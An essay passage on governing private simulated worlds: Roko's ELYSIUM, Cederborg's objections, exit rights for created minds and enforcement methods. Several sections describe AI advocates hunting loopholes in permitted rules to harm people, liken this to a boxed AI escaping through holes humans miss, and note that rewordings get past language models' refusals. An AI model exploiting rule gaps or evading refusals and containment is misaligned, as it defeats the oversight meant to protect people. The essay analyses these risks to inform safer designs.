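A replica of a person can be used against that person even if its owner treats it kindly. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with exact copies of a digital mind could experiment on them to find its psychological weaknesses, then use the perfected attack on every other copy. An owner who wanted an outsider's fortune could try ten thousand appeals on a replica and send the real person the one that worked. Because this involves no torture, a rule against it would have to forbid making replicas of other people without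 their permission. The rule would also have to specify how close a likeness counts as a replica, and attackers would look for minds just outside that definition.

### A legal way to punish a heretic

Cederborg described an attack of this kind in October 2024, in the discussion under Roko's post. To be generous to the plan, Cederborg assumed that every rule in it had been successfully implemented and that every advocate represented its owner perfectly.

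In this example, Bob doesn't want to hurt anyone or use his world as a weapon. He would prefer that there were no heretics and that nobody suffered. But he believes that an ethical AI must punish any heretics who do exist, and it is important to him that an ethical AI built his world. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate has to find a way to punish Steve.

The advocate searches for a mind that it can create without breaking the consent rule or the ban on torture, and whose life would horrify Steve. It finds OldSteve, the altered version of Steve from the last section, who consents because he thinks he has a duty to exist. OldSteve suffers terribly because of how his mind works, so nobody is torturing him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself, and if he didn't, the advocate would have designed some other mind. The advocate then makes many slightly different OldSteves and keeps them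 alive for a long time.

A host could close this gap with either a ceiling on suffering or the misery test, since each would rule out OldSteve. Cederborg accepts this but denies that it would make Steve safe, because the advocate would keep looking for other gaps. With a ceiling in place, for example, it might create a replica of Steve who spends his days betraying everything Steve believes in but is content, so no rule about suffering would apply.

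Cederborg deals less convincingly with Roko's rule against weapons. The example mentions the rule only to say that Bob has no wish to break it. But Bob's advocate creates OldSteve to punish someone outside, which is using a world as a weapon in any ordinary sense. If a host perfectly enforced a rule against that purpose, the advocate could not create OldSteve or any substitute to punish that person. The argument therefore works best against rules that list forbidden acts.

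A rule about purposes would be hard to apply, though, because another owner might create the same mind for a tragic drama and know nothing about Steve. To tell the two cases apart, the host would have to know why each advocate acted as it did.

Roko first replied that the problem would arise only if advocates had vastly more power to find and carry out plans than the AIs that check for aggression, and saw no reason to expect that. Roko added that in present-day society the state is more often too strong for the individual. Roko also thought that a police force that could read minds and did nothing else should be able to prevent the few long-distance vendettas that remained.

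Cederborg answered that the example already assumed perfect enforcement. More police would not help, because OldSteve's creation does not break the rules they would enforce. Cederborg preferred to compare the problem to keeping a clever AI inside a box. Closing every hole that a human can find is not enough if the AI tries to get out, since it may find one that no human could.

Roko answered that an AI-assisted negotiation might produce the rules. This weakens the comparison with the box, since the drafters might be as clever as the advocates. It also makes the result depend on how the negotiation works, and some procedures reward participants for wanting to do harm.

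### Hiding Steve from Bob

Roko then suggested a "cosmic block", which would let people stop some or all other worlds from knowing about them. The only exceptions would be a fixed set of tests, such as whether torture is happening. Bob's advocate could not want anything for Steve, because it would not know that Steve existed.

Cederborg first took this to mean blocking information about what happens inside each world, and objected that it would leave Steve worse off. A test for torture would not detect OldSteve, so Steve would never learn that he had anything to object to. Roko asked how Bob could want to create OldSteve if the block had deleted Steve from Bob's memory. Cederborg realised only then that the plan might involve erasing everyone's memories.

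Roko saw one gap in the idea. Bob might remember Eve, whose personality is similar to Steve's, and create OldEve instead, since the desire to harm people like Eve is the same as the desire to harm people like Steve. Roko looked for an answer in *Archipelago*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about a world of separate communities, in which a central government teaches every child about the alternatives and lets them opt out. OldSteve could have the same education and the same choice. Cederborg replied that OldSteve lacks no information, and that moving would not help him either because he would take the cause of his suffering with him.

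Erasing Steve from Bob's memory would not remove the motive. Bob's duty concerns heretics in general, so his advocate would still want to find any who exist. Cederborg lists several ways in which it might find Steve:

- Advocates who are planning a shared world would exchange detailed information about the people who might live in it.
- Advocates who argue over what happens in each other's worlds would learn about the people who object.
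- Steve has affected his family, his classmates, his colleagues and his online communities, and those effects would remain after the memories had gone.

A thorough deletion would also damage the people it was meant to protect. Bob would lose his memories of Steve and of every conversation that mentioned Steve. Two friends who nearly stopped speaking over an argument about him would no longer know why things had been awkward between them. The block would fail if their advocates could work out what was missing. Otherwise, the advocates would have to infer what their owners would want on reflection from an incomplete record. The advocates could not help draft the rules for deletion, because they would represent people whose memories the host had already erased.

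The block itself could be used as a weapon. A man who had abused his wife could block her world, and she would lose her memory of what he did, so she could not accuse him. Roko did not propose a safeguard against this. A weaker block that stopped new information but left old memories alone would avoid the problem. It could protect people who had never met, but it would not protect Steve if Bob already knew him.

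### Paying to stop a computation

Roko suggested a kind of simulated war. If one person uses some amount of resources on a computation, anyone else may give up the same amount to stop it, and the host destroys both sides' resources, for instance by using them to mine Bitcoin. Roko reasoned that nobody would then need to attack ELYSIUM to stop something inside it. Since both sides would lose resources, they would have a strong reason to negotiate first.

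Cederborg objects that some people would hardly miss the resources. Suppose that every owner receives 100 units of computing power. Ten people want only long, quiet lives, which take 10 units each, so together they can spare 900 of their 1,000 units. Nine people they dislike have 900 units in total. Without giving up anything they care about, the ten can use their spare units to stop every computation in the nine's worlds, which kills the nine if they live as software.

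A small majority could do the same to everyone else. In a population of 100, a majority of 55 has 5,500 units and the other 45 have 4,500. The majority spends 4,500 to cancel the minority's 4,500, so the host destroys 9,000 of the 10,000 units.

| | Ten against nine | 55 against 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' units | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| Targets' units | 900 | 4,500 |
| Units destroyed | 1,800 | 9,000 |
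| Units the attackers keep | 100 (10 each) | 1,000 (about 18 each) |

Striking first would not save the targets. Each unit a group uses removes one of the other group's units, so the larger group always wins and keeps the difference. If the nine targets used all 900 of their units, the ten attackers would still have the 100 they need.

The less a group's members need for themselves, the smaller the majority they need to shut down everyone else. Let *f* be the group's share of the population and *n* the fraction of their resources that its members need for themselves. The group can spare *f*(1 − *n*) and has to match everyone else's share, 1 − *f*, so it succeeds if *f* is at least 1/(2 − *n*). If members need a tenth of their resources, 53 people out of 100 are enough, and if they need half, it takes 67. The scheme therefore gives the most power to people with modest needs and strong dislikes,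 while people whose own plans use up their whole share have nothing left to attack anyone with.

A host could fix the worst of this. Roko described the scheme as war on "narrow issues", which suggests that it was not meant to cover everything in a person's world. The host could protect the 10 units that each person needs to stay alive, though the ten attackers could still reduce the other nine people to bare survival. It could also make attackers use up ten units to cancel one. The ten attackers' spare 900 units would then cancel only 90, less than one person's world.

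But requiring a larger sacrifice would make it harder to stop real cruelty, because under this scheme stopping a torturer takes as large a sacrifice as stopping a gardener. Suppose that Bob's advocate devotes 60 units to OldSteves and that Steve somehow finds out. Under Roko's original rate, Steve has to sacrifice 60 of his own 100 units to stop it. At ten to one, he would need 600. Bob loses nothing he values if he had no other use for his 60 units.

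Roko also argued, in reply to the case of the 55 percent, that if ELYSIUM forbade a majority to destroy everyone else, a majority prepared to spend most of its resources on doing so would rationally try to stop anyone from building ELYSIUM. With more than half of all resources, it would probably succeed. Cederborg answered that this assumes ordinary people before the arrival of powerful AI are already as coordinated as their advocates would be afterwards. And the majority in the example hurts the minority because it loses nothing it cares about by doing so, so it would not necessarily run a serious risk to keep the option open.

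Cederborg has the stronger argument. A mild preference is enough to motivate cruelty that requires little sacrifice, and plenty of people will do something they would never fight for if they have to give up nothing to do it. Even if Roko is right about such a majority, the minority would be hard to protect under any plan, so this is not a reason to favour this one.

### Spite without threats

The ten could also use their spare resources for blackmail. They could threaten to kill one person after another unless each agreed to live differently, and carry out the threat only when somebody refused. Cederborg calculates that they could continue until nine people had chosen to die rather than obey.

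Roko replied that this assumes the system allows threats, and that a utopia that allowed them would lose most of its value because it would bring back the organised crime and extortion of real history. Most countries already punish the mere threat of force, and take more from the criminal than the threat could have gained. Roko wanted to prevent people from making threats they would not carry out, while still letting them protest in ways that leave both sides somewhat worse off, such as civil disobedience.

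A ban like that works on people who are bluffing. A gangster who wants a shopkeeper's money has no particular wish to burn down the shop, so if he isn't allowed to threaten arson, he has no reason to prepare for it. Bostrom and Shulman similarly hope that AI could make commitments credible and discourage hardball tactics that leave everyone worse off.

Cederborg's attackers have different preferences. They most want their target to obey, but if the target refuses, they would rather spend resources on hurting that person than leave them alone. They never bluff, and if the host forbids the threat, they do the harm without warning. In the case of the 55 percent, nobody makes a threat. Banning threats could even leave some targets worse off, because someone who would have given in never gets the chance. The host has to forbid the destruction itself to protect people from spite.

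How much this matters depends on how many spiteful people there are. A reader of Cederborg's 2023 post argued that true fanatics are rare, and that people who call for eternal torture are confused and would change their minds on reflection. This is a reasonable hope for ELYSIUM, where advocates are supposed to act on what people would want after reflection. But nobody has evidence about what a convinced fanatic would want after unlimited reflection.

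Even a small number of fanatics might have power in a negotiation. Cederborg's 2023 post examined a proposal for a single AI that would act on the wishes of all humanity. Delegates for each person would bargain as if a random person's choice would decide everything if they failed to agree. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note that a reader quotes beneath the post, and gave an example. Suppose that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to each of the others, a failure to agree is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would hand the entire future to the 1 percent in return for being left unharmed.

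Roko's negotiation doesn't have to start from a random dictator, but anyone who relies on AI-assisted bargaining to produce good rules has to choose some starting point. Cederborg notes that the flaw in the random-dictator starting point went unnoticed for years.

### Should the rules cover goals as well as acts?

Roko and Cederborg disagree more deeply about when to intervene. Roko would let each advocate take on its owner's wishes and then restrict what it can know and do. Cederborg thinks this creates a huge number of clever AIs that want to hurt people, and then relies on a rulebook to hold them back. He would intervene earlier, by giving each person influence over the goals any powerful AI may adopt about them.

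*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* contains the most concrete version of this. Under its rule, the AI would consider a preference about Steve only if the preference counts as concern for his well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. Cederborg wrote the rule for an AI that serves all of humanity, but it also works for advocates. Bob's advocate would build Bob's world and pursue his other wishes but ignore his wish to punish Steve, so it would have no reason to search for OldSteve.

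Roko objected that influence over the preferences of a single entity is "much more conflict-y" than control over separate places. Cederborg answers that contradictions arise when people control outcomes. If two people disagree about how an AI should treat a historical monument, they can't both have their way. But each can veto goals about themselves, because vetoes only remove goals, and removing one person's hostile goal never requires keeping another's. This seems logically correct.

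There would still be conflict in the everyday sense, because Bob would think his advocate was behaving immorally. *A necessary membrane formalism feature* gives the harsher example of Gregg, who demands that any AI hurt heretics as much as possible and sincerely rejects letting heretics object. Cederborg does not try to satisfy Gregg, because no plan that satisfied him could protect most people.

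Roko came close to the same position in saying that Bob's advocate should not be allowed to want anything for Steve. But Roko would make the advocate ignorant of Steve, whereas Cederborg would let it know about Steve and have it disregard the hostile wish. Cederborg's method does not require erasing memories, and it still allows kindness, such as helping Bob plan a surprise party for Steve.

### Is the proposal specific enough to judge?

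*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) gives a fairly clear case. Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain the kind of person who likes doing it, but everyone else wants an AI to change him. The change would have no side effects, and nobody has any views about personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that gives him meaningful influence over goals about himself will leave him alone. Meaningful influence therefore has to mean much more than one vote among billions.

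The rule itself is less clear, starting with what makes a preference "about" Steve. Bob wants to punish heretics and may never have heard of Steve. If the rule covers only preferences that name Steve, it misses Bob's wish, the case that motivated it. If it covers every preference about a group that includes him, Steve might be able to veto a wish that all citizens obey the law. Cederborg plainly means the rule to cover Bob's wish, but does not say which other preferences it covers.

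"Concern for well-being" is just as open to interpretation. An inquisitor may sincerely believe that pain will save Steve's soul. Dave's neighbours might want to stop him for the sake of his joints, and the rule would let the AI consider their concern, even though Dave is supposed to be the clear case in which the AI leaves him alone. The host could let each person define their own well-being, but then the exception for concern adds little to the requirement of approval, and somebody still has to decide whether Steve's approval counts if he is confused or mistaken.

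It is also uncertain who gets a say. Cederborg offers influence to the people an AI takes its goals from, which leaves out created minds such as OldSteve. If an owner wanted an OldSteve for a drama and had no interest in Steve, it is unclear whether Steve could object on the ground that OldSteve is really him. Giving created minds a say would help some of them, but an owner could have minds made that approve of anything.

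The host would still need rules about acts, because much harm doesn't require a hostile goal. An advocate might delete Steve's world just to get more computing power, and a careless researcher might release a pathogen they never meant to use on anyone.

Cederborg concedes much of this. Cederborg's posts describe influence over goals as necessary but not sufficient for a safe design, and Cederborg admits that it will often be unclear whether a design has it. The requirement is meant to rule out designs that clearly lack such influence. A necessary feature can be a weak guarantee, as Gregg's case shows. He would reject any AI that most people could accept, so his rejection is a necessary feature of an acceptable AI, but he would also reject an AI that tortured everyone, including the faithful.

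The proposal is specific enough to rule out ELYSIUM as Roko described it, because Steve has no say in what billions of advocates want to do about him. It is not yet specific enough to judge as an alternative to ELYSIUM, because nobody has defined its main terms or worked out how such an advocate would behave.

The case for rejecting ELYSIUM because it fails the test depends on Cederborg's premise that a clever AI that wants to hurt someone will always find a permitted way to do it. This premise is plausible if humans write a list of forbidden acts, but much less certain if the rule forbids any act whose purpose is to hurt an outsider and AIs as capable as the advocates enforce it. But to enforce that rule, the host would have to read the advocates' goals, which Cederborg's proposal also requires. A host that could do this would be wiser to refuse to run an advocate with a hostile goal than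 to run it and try to outwit it indefinitely.

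## Does a right to leave protect the people inside?

Liberal political philosophers argue that a community may live as it likes, however strict or strange, as long as its members can leave. This safeguard is simpler than a list of forbidden acts or goals. If it worked in private worlds, a host would hardly need to define torture or consent, because anyone who disliked their treatment would leave.

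### The liberal idea

The version of the right to leave in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* fits private worlds unusually well, because it begins with people who can create other people. Nozick asks readers to imagine a world to live in, with any inhabitants they like, including people who have never existed. Every rational inhabitant may then stay or leave for a world they imagine themselves, whose rational inhabitants may do the same. Nozick calls such worlds "associations" and uses "east-berlin" for a world that stops some inhabitants from leaving.

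A tyrant could not hold an association together. If an owner exploited everyone else, they would all be better off in an identical world without the owner, so they would move there. More generally, Nozick argues that nobody can take more from a lasting association than the other members gain from that person's presence. Suppose a hundred courtiers enjoy an owner's company enough to give up five hours a week for it. If the owner demands six, they will prefer an identical palace without the owner.

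This argument fails if the owner can create courtiers who want nothing except to serve. To prevent this, Nozick forbids imagining people designed to want to live in that particular world above all others, even as "abject slaves". He also forbids giving them a past that the creator knows will produce that desire. The ban doesn't cover effects that the creator fails to foresee, since "If he doesn't know about it, he can't exploit it." An owner with a superintelligent advocate could abuse that exception by never asking how the advocate chose the courtiers. Bader's *The framework for utopia* mentions the simpler restriction of generating the inhabitants at random. A host could try this by letting owners choose the size of a city but not the temperaments of its people, so an owner who wanted a particular kind of friend would have to look for one.

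The political theorist Chandran Kukathas applied the idea to real societies in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He pictures a free society as a collection of islands, each with its own customs. In his view, the state should let groups run their own affairs, even in illiberal ways, provided that members are free to leave. Nozick believes his framework amounts to a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force. Kukathas disagrees, according to the blog post *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*. Nozick's claim looks especially doubtful for created minds, because a host would have to intervene a great deal in worlds it is supposed to leave alone to guarantee that those minds could leave.

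Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) gives the central government more duties. A wizard reveals some empty islands and offers a free ship to any group large enough to found a colony. The central government stops the colonies from invading or polluting one another and lets each colony decide how much outside news and entertainment to accept. Anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket at a government embassy, and the government destroys any city that tries to stop them.

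Alexander realises that a ticket is little use to an abused child who doesn't know that escape is possible, or who feels too guilty to try. So the government also enforces strict laws on child-rearing and requires every child to take a class from a government representative about the other colonies and how to reach them. The list of destinations always begins with the capital, a neutral city that admits everyone.

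Alexander also hopes that departures will improve the places people leave, because a factory owner whose workers can all get a free ticket to a better job will have to treat them well. But this works only if the owner needs those workers. The owner of a private world can replace a footman the day he leaves, so only the footman who leaves is better off.

### Okin's objection

In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected that the people who most need to leave a group are often the least able to. She was concerned with girls and women in patriarchal groups, where a girl may get less schooling than her brothers, marry young and grow up believing that a good woman obeys. Such a girl has the same formal right to leave as her brothers, but much less chance of using it. According to the summary of Kukathas's chapter *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013),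 the nature of the right depends on the group, the society outside it, and the role and status of the person who wants to leave.

Even people who aren't oppressed seldom leave for political reasons. Alexander points out that Americans can move to a state with different laws by driving there and renting a room, but few do, because their jobs, friends and families are where they already live.

Bader explains why this matters for Nozick's argument. Staying in a community shows that people think it the best one available only if leaving involves no expense or hardship and nobody is forcing them to stay. A host therefore couldn't judge a private world by counting departures, because if nobody leaves, the residents could be either content or trapped.

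### What a created mind needs in order to leave

Created minds are worse off than the girls Okin wrote about, because an owner can design the mind itself as well as its upbringing. To leave, a created mind has to know that an outside exists and be able to want to go there. It also has to be able to ask to leave without the owner blocking the request, and to have somewhere to live with enough computing power to run it.

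#### Knowing that there is an outside

Ilse, the weaver in an owner's medieval city, doesn't know that her world runs on a computer. The host could send a teacher to every village, as Alexander's government does, but then the owner would no longer have a medieval city, because the people in it would know that somebody had built them for entertainment.

Nozick rejects compulsory information programmes for adults who join a new community, because he considers them paternalistic. But he thinks children must somehow learn what else the world offers, even if their parents would rather they didn't. Ilse is more like the children. Nozick also notes that "don't join" is a better answer to unhappy members than "leave", but Ilse never had the chance to refuse.

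The host might compromise by taking Ilse out of the city once a year, explaining everything and asking whether she wants to go back. If she does, the host erases her memory of the visit, with her permission. The owner keeps a convincing city, and Ilse gets a real choice. However, she is deciding for her later self, who will live through the next twelve months without knowing that she can leave. If plague breaks out in March, the host should ask her again before the year is up.

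Nozick gives the right to leave only to rational beings, meaning those with whatever properties give humans their full rights. Somebody else would have to decide when to take created minds such as dogs and babies out of a world.

#### Being able to want to go

An owner could design Ilse never to want to leave, which would be engineered consent to staying. Each year she would understand the offer to leave and decline it, even if the owner had beaten her that morning. Her right to leave would be useless to her, though Nozick's ban on such designs would protect her.

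Owners can also use ordinary attachments to keep people from leaving. A mother will not walk out of a dungeon if her daughter has to stay, and the daughter might be a non-sentient character that the owner added for this purpose. The host could send the daughter out with her. But if it first told the mother that her daughter was not sentient, she would lose the person she was trying to save.

It is also unclear whether people may give up the right to leave. Unlike Mill, Nozick thinks a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. An owner could then have every new mind sign away its right to leave in its first minute. Nozick might object that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody else may choose for them. A designer who makes a mind eager to sign has arguably made that choice for it.

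#### A way to ask

In an online discussion about a utopia in virtual reality, the proposer suggested giving people buttons that control pain and that nobody else could take away. A sceptic replied that victims of online harassment already have such a button, since they can close the window or switch off the computer, but doubted that this works very well. The proposer left the problem for later, because the plan was meant only as an outcome better than human extinction.

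The sceptic's comparison shows the problem with a button that only removes the victim. Someone who logs off to escape harassment may lose friends or a livelihood, while the harassers lose nothing. A button that stopped the pain and let the victim stay would be better. But harassers can't physically stop their victims from logging off, whereas the owner of a private world could keep Ilse from pressing the button by tying her up, telling her it is cursed, or pausing her whenever she reaches for it.

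Owners could also build false exits. A stranger offers one of Ilse's neighbours a door to a better world, and it opens into a cellar. After a few of these tricks, Ilse will run from the host's real messenger. So the host needs a way to reach her and recognise her answer without relying on anything the owner controls, which depends on how the host builds the software. The host also has to decide what counts as a request to leave. A prisoner who begs to get out is clearly making one. A teenager who shouts that he wishes he were anywhere else may not mean it, so the host should ask him once he has calmed down.

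A right to leave doesn't help a mind that the host doesn't know about. Bostrom and Shulman warn that somebody could create and imprison digital minds invisibly inside one computer. The right therefore depends on a reliable record of who is in each world.

The record has to include saved copies. Bostrom and Shulman think that a mind can survive being "teleported" from one computer to another. In practice, that would probably mean copying the mind and deleting the original. If the owner has kept a backup of Ilse, they can start it the morning after she leaves. One Ilse will then be free in the capital while another is at her loom in the city, with no memory of having asked to go.

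#### Somewhere to live

An emigrant needs a place that accepts arrivals, so the host would have to run something like Alexander's capital, a public world open to every mind. Some created minds could not live there, and others would be no better off. A mermaid may have a body and senses that work only in an ocean with its own physics. Robo-Jeeves, the butler who wants whatever his owner wants, would have nothing to do there. OldSteve would be as miserable in the capital as anywhere else.

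The host could build the mermaid a piece of ocean, but she would be alone in it unless others of her kind left too. A simpler rule would forbid owners to create any mind that could not live tolerably in the public world. That rule would restrict how minds are designed, though, and owners would have to give up some of their more exotic companions.

In all these cases, the right to leave works best for minds that are least at the owner's mercy, such as an adult copied from a volunteer, with a human body, ordinary wishes and a memory of the outside. It can't replace a ban on torture or a limit on suffering, but it helps with the mild, constant humiliation that those rules don't cover, because a courtier can leave without proving that anyone wronged her.

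### Who pays for those who leave?

A mind that leaves needs computing power, which someone has to give up. Suppose every owner has 100 units and every created mind is entitled to one unit if it leaves. If the owner must provide that unit, an owner who creates 100 minds could lose all 100 units. An owner who wants to be sure of keeping 10 units to live on can create at most 90 minds.

Many owners would want more minds, because minds that share a city may each take few resources to run. An owner might fit in 500, expect 2 percent to leave, and set aside 10 units. Like a bank's reserve, this one would fail if too many people drew on it at once, and people often want to leave at the same time and for the same reason. If the owner turns cruel, all 500 will ask to go, but the reserve will support only ten. Even if the host confiscates all 100 units, 400 minds will have nothing to live on.

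So an owner with 100 units cannot safely create more than 100 minds. The limit also has to cover children born in the city and backups that the owner restarts. Otherwise, if 100 settlers have 100 children, 200 minds will depend on a guarantee that covers only 100.

An owner who must give up a unit each time a mind leaves also has a reason to prevent departures, and can save the unit by hiding the exit or designing a more contented weaver. The host could avoid this by taking the unit from the owner when each mind is created and giving it to that mind, which could spend it in the owner's world or take it elsewhere. The owner would then save nothing by keeping anyone in.

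#### If the public pays

If the public pays for departures, owners no longer save anything by trapping people, but they can profit by creating people who will leave. Suppose 1,000 owners each put 10 of their 100 units into a common fund, for a total of 10,000. One owner quickly creates 10,000 simple minds that all ask to leave on the same day. They empty the fund, so a prisoner who escapes from another world the next morning gets nothing. If the minds are also designed to be loyal, they will use their units however their creator likes, so an owner who began the day with 90 units ends it in control of 10,090.

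Bostrom and Shulman make the same point about welfare payments. A society that guaranteed every mind a basic income would soon have to regulate reproduction, because digital minds can multiply quickly and cheaply. With humans, the problem would arise only in the very long run. A guaranteed place outside a private world is a kind of basic income, so it needs a similar limit on reproduction.

Bostrom and Shulman also consider what to do about illegally mass-produced copies. The law might limit the copies' political power, so that nobody gains by making them. Limiting their right to leave would also remove the profit, but it would trap the victims of the offence. The host could fine the owner instead, but an owner with 90 units can't pay for 10,000 minds, so the host would have to stop the owner from creating them.

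#### If the leaver pays

People who leave might have to pay some of the cost themselves. Nozick mentions a person whose community paid for their education on the understanding that they would use it there, and leaves open what that person owes or may take with them. Alexander worries about parents who use a colony's expensive schools and then move somewhere with lower taxes. He would charge them extra tax in their new home. But he sees that this could make a lesbian who fled a hostile colony pay the people who had oppressed her, so perhaps the money should go to the central government. Courts have sometimes sided with the community. In 1970, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give two expelled members of a Hutterite colony a share of its property.

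An owner could go further and claim that Ilse owes them the cost of creating her, and that she has no right to leave with a mind they designed. Bostrom and Shulman accept that individual AIs may need some limits on selling the valuable intellectual property they embody, so that developers still have a reason to invest. That might justify stopping Ilse from selling copies of herself, but not keeping her in the city until she had paid for her own creation. She never agreed to that debt, and having to work it off would make her a bonded labourer.

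#### Leaving now and settling later

The host can provide an emergency exit with much less computing power by pausing the people who leave and storing them until it has room to run them. A paused mind takes up storage but needs no computation, and it doesn't experience the wait. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that people could store the states of early AI systems and compensate the systems later, once the most urgent safety problems have passed.

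With this arrangement, all 500 of the cruel owner's subjects could leave on the day they asked. If the host confiscated the owner's 100 units, it could also run all 500 at a fifth of normal speed. Life would still feel normal to them, although visitors would seem to talk at five times normal speed.

Pausing makes the limit on new minds less urgent, but the limit is still needed. If owners keep creating minds faster than the host can house them, some of those who leave will stay paused forever, which for them is much the same as being dead.

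## How could the rules be enforced without ending privacy?

Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Abuse inside a computer can be invisible from outside, so they suggest digital minds may need something like child protective services.

But child protection services seldom search homes at random, and usually wait for a teacher, a doctor or a neighbour to report something. Ilse the weaver never meets a doctor from outside, and her neighbours are as much in the owner's power as she is. A host that inspected only on suspicion would rarely have grounds to inspect. To find abuse, a host would have to check every world, including those whose owners are hurting nobody.

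The owner of a simulated world might design a mind that can suffer more than any animal, make a million copies of it and run them a thousand times faster than life. A person secretly torturing animals in a barn can do far less harm, so even if few countries would search every barn to prevent that, the case for enforcing rules in simulated worlds is stronger.

The methods proposed for enforcing the rules differ mainly in how much anyone outside a world has to learn about it.

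### Making owners perceive the suffering they cause

Ziesche and Yampolskiy would enforce their policy by giving the owner an extra sense for suffering. The software would measure indicators of suffering in every character the owner deals with, and the owner would perceive the readings as directly as heat or noise. When a reading passed a set threshold, the owner would have to stop whatever was causing it. If the owner carried on, the software could take control and stop it.

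They prefer this to a simple prohibition because well-meaning owners may not know what hurts an unfamiliar kind of mind. If a mermaid finds the sound of a lute agonising, a rule against hurting her is useless to an owner who doesn't know this. With the sensor, the owner would find out at the first chord, and would gradually learn to avoid causing any pain. Ziesche and Yampolskiy also consider making owners feel the character's pain themselves, but judge that too speculative.

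The sensor is excellent for privacy because its readings go only to the owner and the software, but it is much less reliable at protecting characters. Ziesche and Yampolskiy admit that people with sadomasochistic tendencies might be a troubling exception. A sadist could use its precise readings to learn which cruelties work best and how far to go before the automatic stop. Even a kind owner may react too slowly. If the owner takes one second to respond, a character running at 1,000 times human speed suffers for nearly 17 minutes, so fast characters need the automatic stop from the beginning.

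The sensor also misses any harm that an owner does through other characters. A host could close this gap by tying the stop to the character's condition, whatever the cause, and the stop would then enforce a limit on suffering. The software can halt a beating by restraining the attacker, but in a plague there is nobody to restrain, so it would have to cure the patient or numb the pain. Ziesche and Yampolskiy consider a milder version, in which the owner perceives such distress and is encouraged to help, but they worry that it would spoil the complete freedom the world was supposed to provide.

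All of these versions depend on a measure of suffering that nobody has yet. Ziesche and Yampolskiy are optimistic because software, unlike a body, allows exact and constant measurement. But someone would still have to know which quantity to measure. Doctors can compare a reflex with what patients report, while the designer of a new kind of being, such as a mermaid, has no earlier reports to use.

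### Building limits into the world

Players in a video game can't walk through walls because the software doesn't let them, so nobody has to watch for it. A host could build baseline rules into private worlds in the same way, and would then need to inspect those worlds much less.

The online proposal that would give people pain buttons takes this idea furthest. Its utopia is coarse-grained, made of simple shapes and textures with no atoms underneath. The inhabitants' brains run separately from the scenery and control bodies within it. People would write all the rules in advance, then have a powerful AI make reality match the design, with no additional suffering hidden anywhere. One commenter applied this to pregnancy. A couple would see and feel a baby growing, but no mind would exist until the birth, when the AI would quickly make a child's brain and connect it to the body. The proposer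 agreed with this approach.

This design would make enforcement much easier. An owner could rearrange the landscape but not build a mind out of it, because only the host could add minds. The host would therefore have a complete list of minds without watching what anyone did. Owners also could not edit anybody's desires. The design would need to limit machinery as well as detail, since players have built working computers out of the blocks in Minecraft. The proposer accepts that it would leave little room for science or for people to modify themselves.

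A sceptic in the same discussion objected that some people want virtual hells, and that filtering these out requires deciding what is acceptable, which is still ordinary politics. The proposer conceded this and suggested that a United Nations committee might write the rules. The sceptic also doubted that anyone could correct a mistake once the AI had its goal. The proposer thought the design could at least give people peaceful ways to settle their disagreements.

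#### Rodley's permanent safeguards

In *The Virtual Society*, a master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Waikato, Rodley (2025) imagines a shared virtual society where every citizen also has a private space to change at will, and suggests fixing only a few rules. The main danger Rodley considers is a tyrant seizing the whole simulation, rather than an owner abusing characters, but several of the safeguards could protect characters too. Citizens could always leave, except during temporary confinement for a serious offence, and could always control how much pain they felt.

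A host could enforce the second rule for bodily pain, because its software delivers every sensation to every mind. The host could limit pain to a certain level, so that a hot iron would feel warm. Grief is harder to block, because a mother who watches her daughter's apparent torture receives only ordinary light and sound, and her grief comes from what she believes is happening.

Built-in rules can also have bugs. Rodley gives the example of racing games in which players have found glitches that let them skip most of the track and still complete a lap. Those players were hobbyists, but an owner might have a superintelligent advocate looking for glitches, and a single glitch might be enough to get around the rules.

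A host can't repair a glitch in a rule that it has made impossible to change. Rodley also worries that too many fixed rules would leave later generations with outdated restrictions, and so would keep the list short and make it hard to amend, like a constitution. A host could make the ban on unwanted pain permanent while letting programmers fix the software that enforces it. But anyone able to fix that software could also weaken it, which again raises the question of who controls changes.

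#### Privacy through opacity

Rodley hopes the simulation's complexity will help protect privacy. The AI that turns a person's brain activity into a world would be a black box whose inner workings even its developers can't follow. Rodley concludes that a snooper who examined it could not extract anything personal.

Opacity alone is weak protection, because a snooper who can copy a scene on its way to the owner's mind doesn't need to understand how the AI made it. Rodley also wants to make the experiences inaccessible, but that takes encryption or some other barrier. If opacity did work, it would hide torture as well as harmless private activity.

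A more useful idea is to have the software refuse certain requests. In Rodley's example, a man asks for a house whose interior exactly matches his neighbour's. The program refuses, refuses again when he asks for an almost perfect copy, and may flag him if he keeps trying. The same method could enforce a rule against replicating other people's minds without permission. But to recognise near-copies, the program would need detailed descriptions of everyone who might be copied, and that collection would be very valuable to thieves. Rodley cites ChatGPT's refusals to explain bomb-making as evidence that such blocks can work, but people have often found wordings that get past language models' refusals.

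Rodley's emergency measures would act on a whole society. If a routine scan found that citizens could no longer leave, the system would disconnect them and help them move elsewhere. If it detected prolonged suffering across the population, it could return the simulation to its original settings. Neither measure suits a private world very well. One prisoner's suffering would hardly affect a population's average, and a reset that clears every change might also delete the minds created since the simulation began, so the host would have to move them out first.

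### Allowing only minds that the host can read

Bradley and Saad, who imagined the emulation Emma, also proposed a strategy called Access Monitor Prevent. A host would create an advanced digital mind only if there was good reason to think its experiences resembled those of a human in the same functional state. The host would then monitor the mind for the signs that accompany suffering in humans and keep it out of any state that showed them.

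The host checks whether a mind qualifies by asking if someone could turn it into a normally functioning human by small steps, without ever changing how it works. Each step may replace no more than ten percent of the system. The conversion must be possible under the laws of nature, but nobody has to carry it out.

The reason for trusting this test is Chalmers's dancing qualia argument, a close relative of his argument about replacing neurons with chips. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) It runs as follows:

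1. Suppose that a woman looking at a red apple sees red, while a silicon system that works exactly as her brain does sees green.
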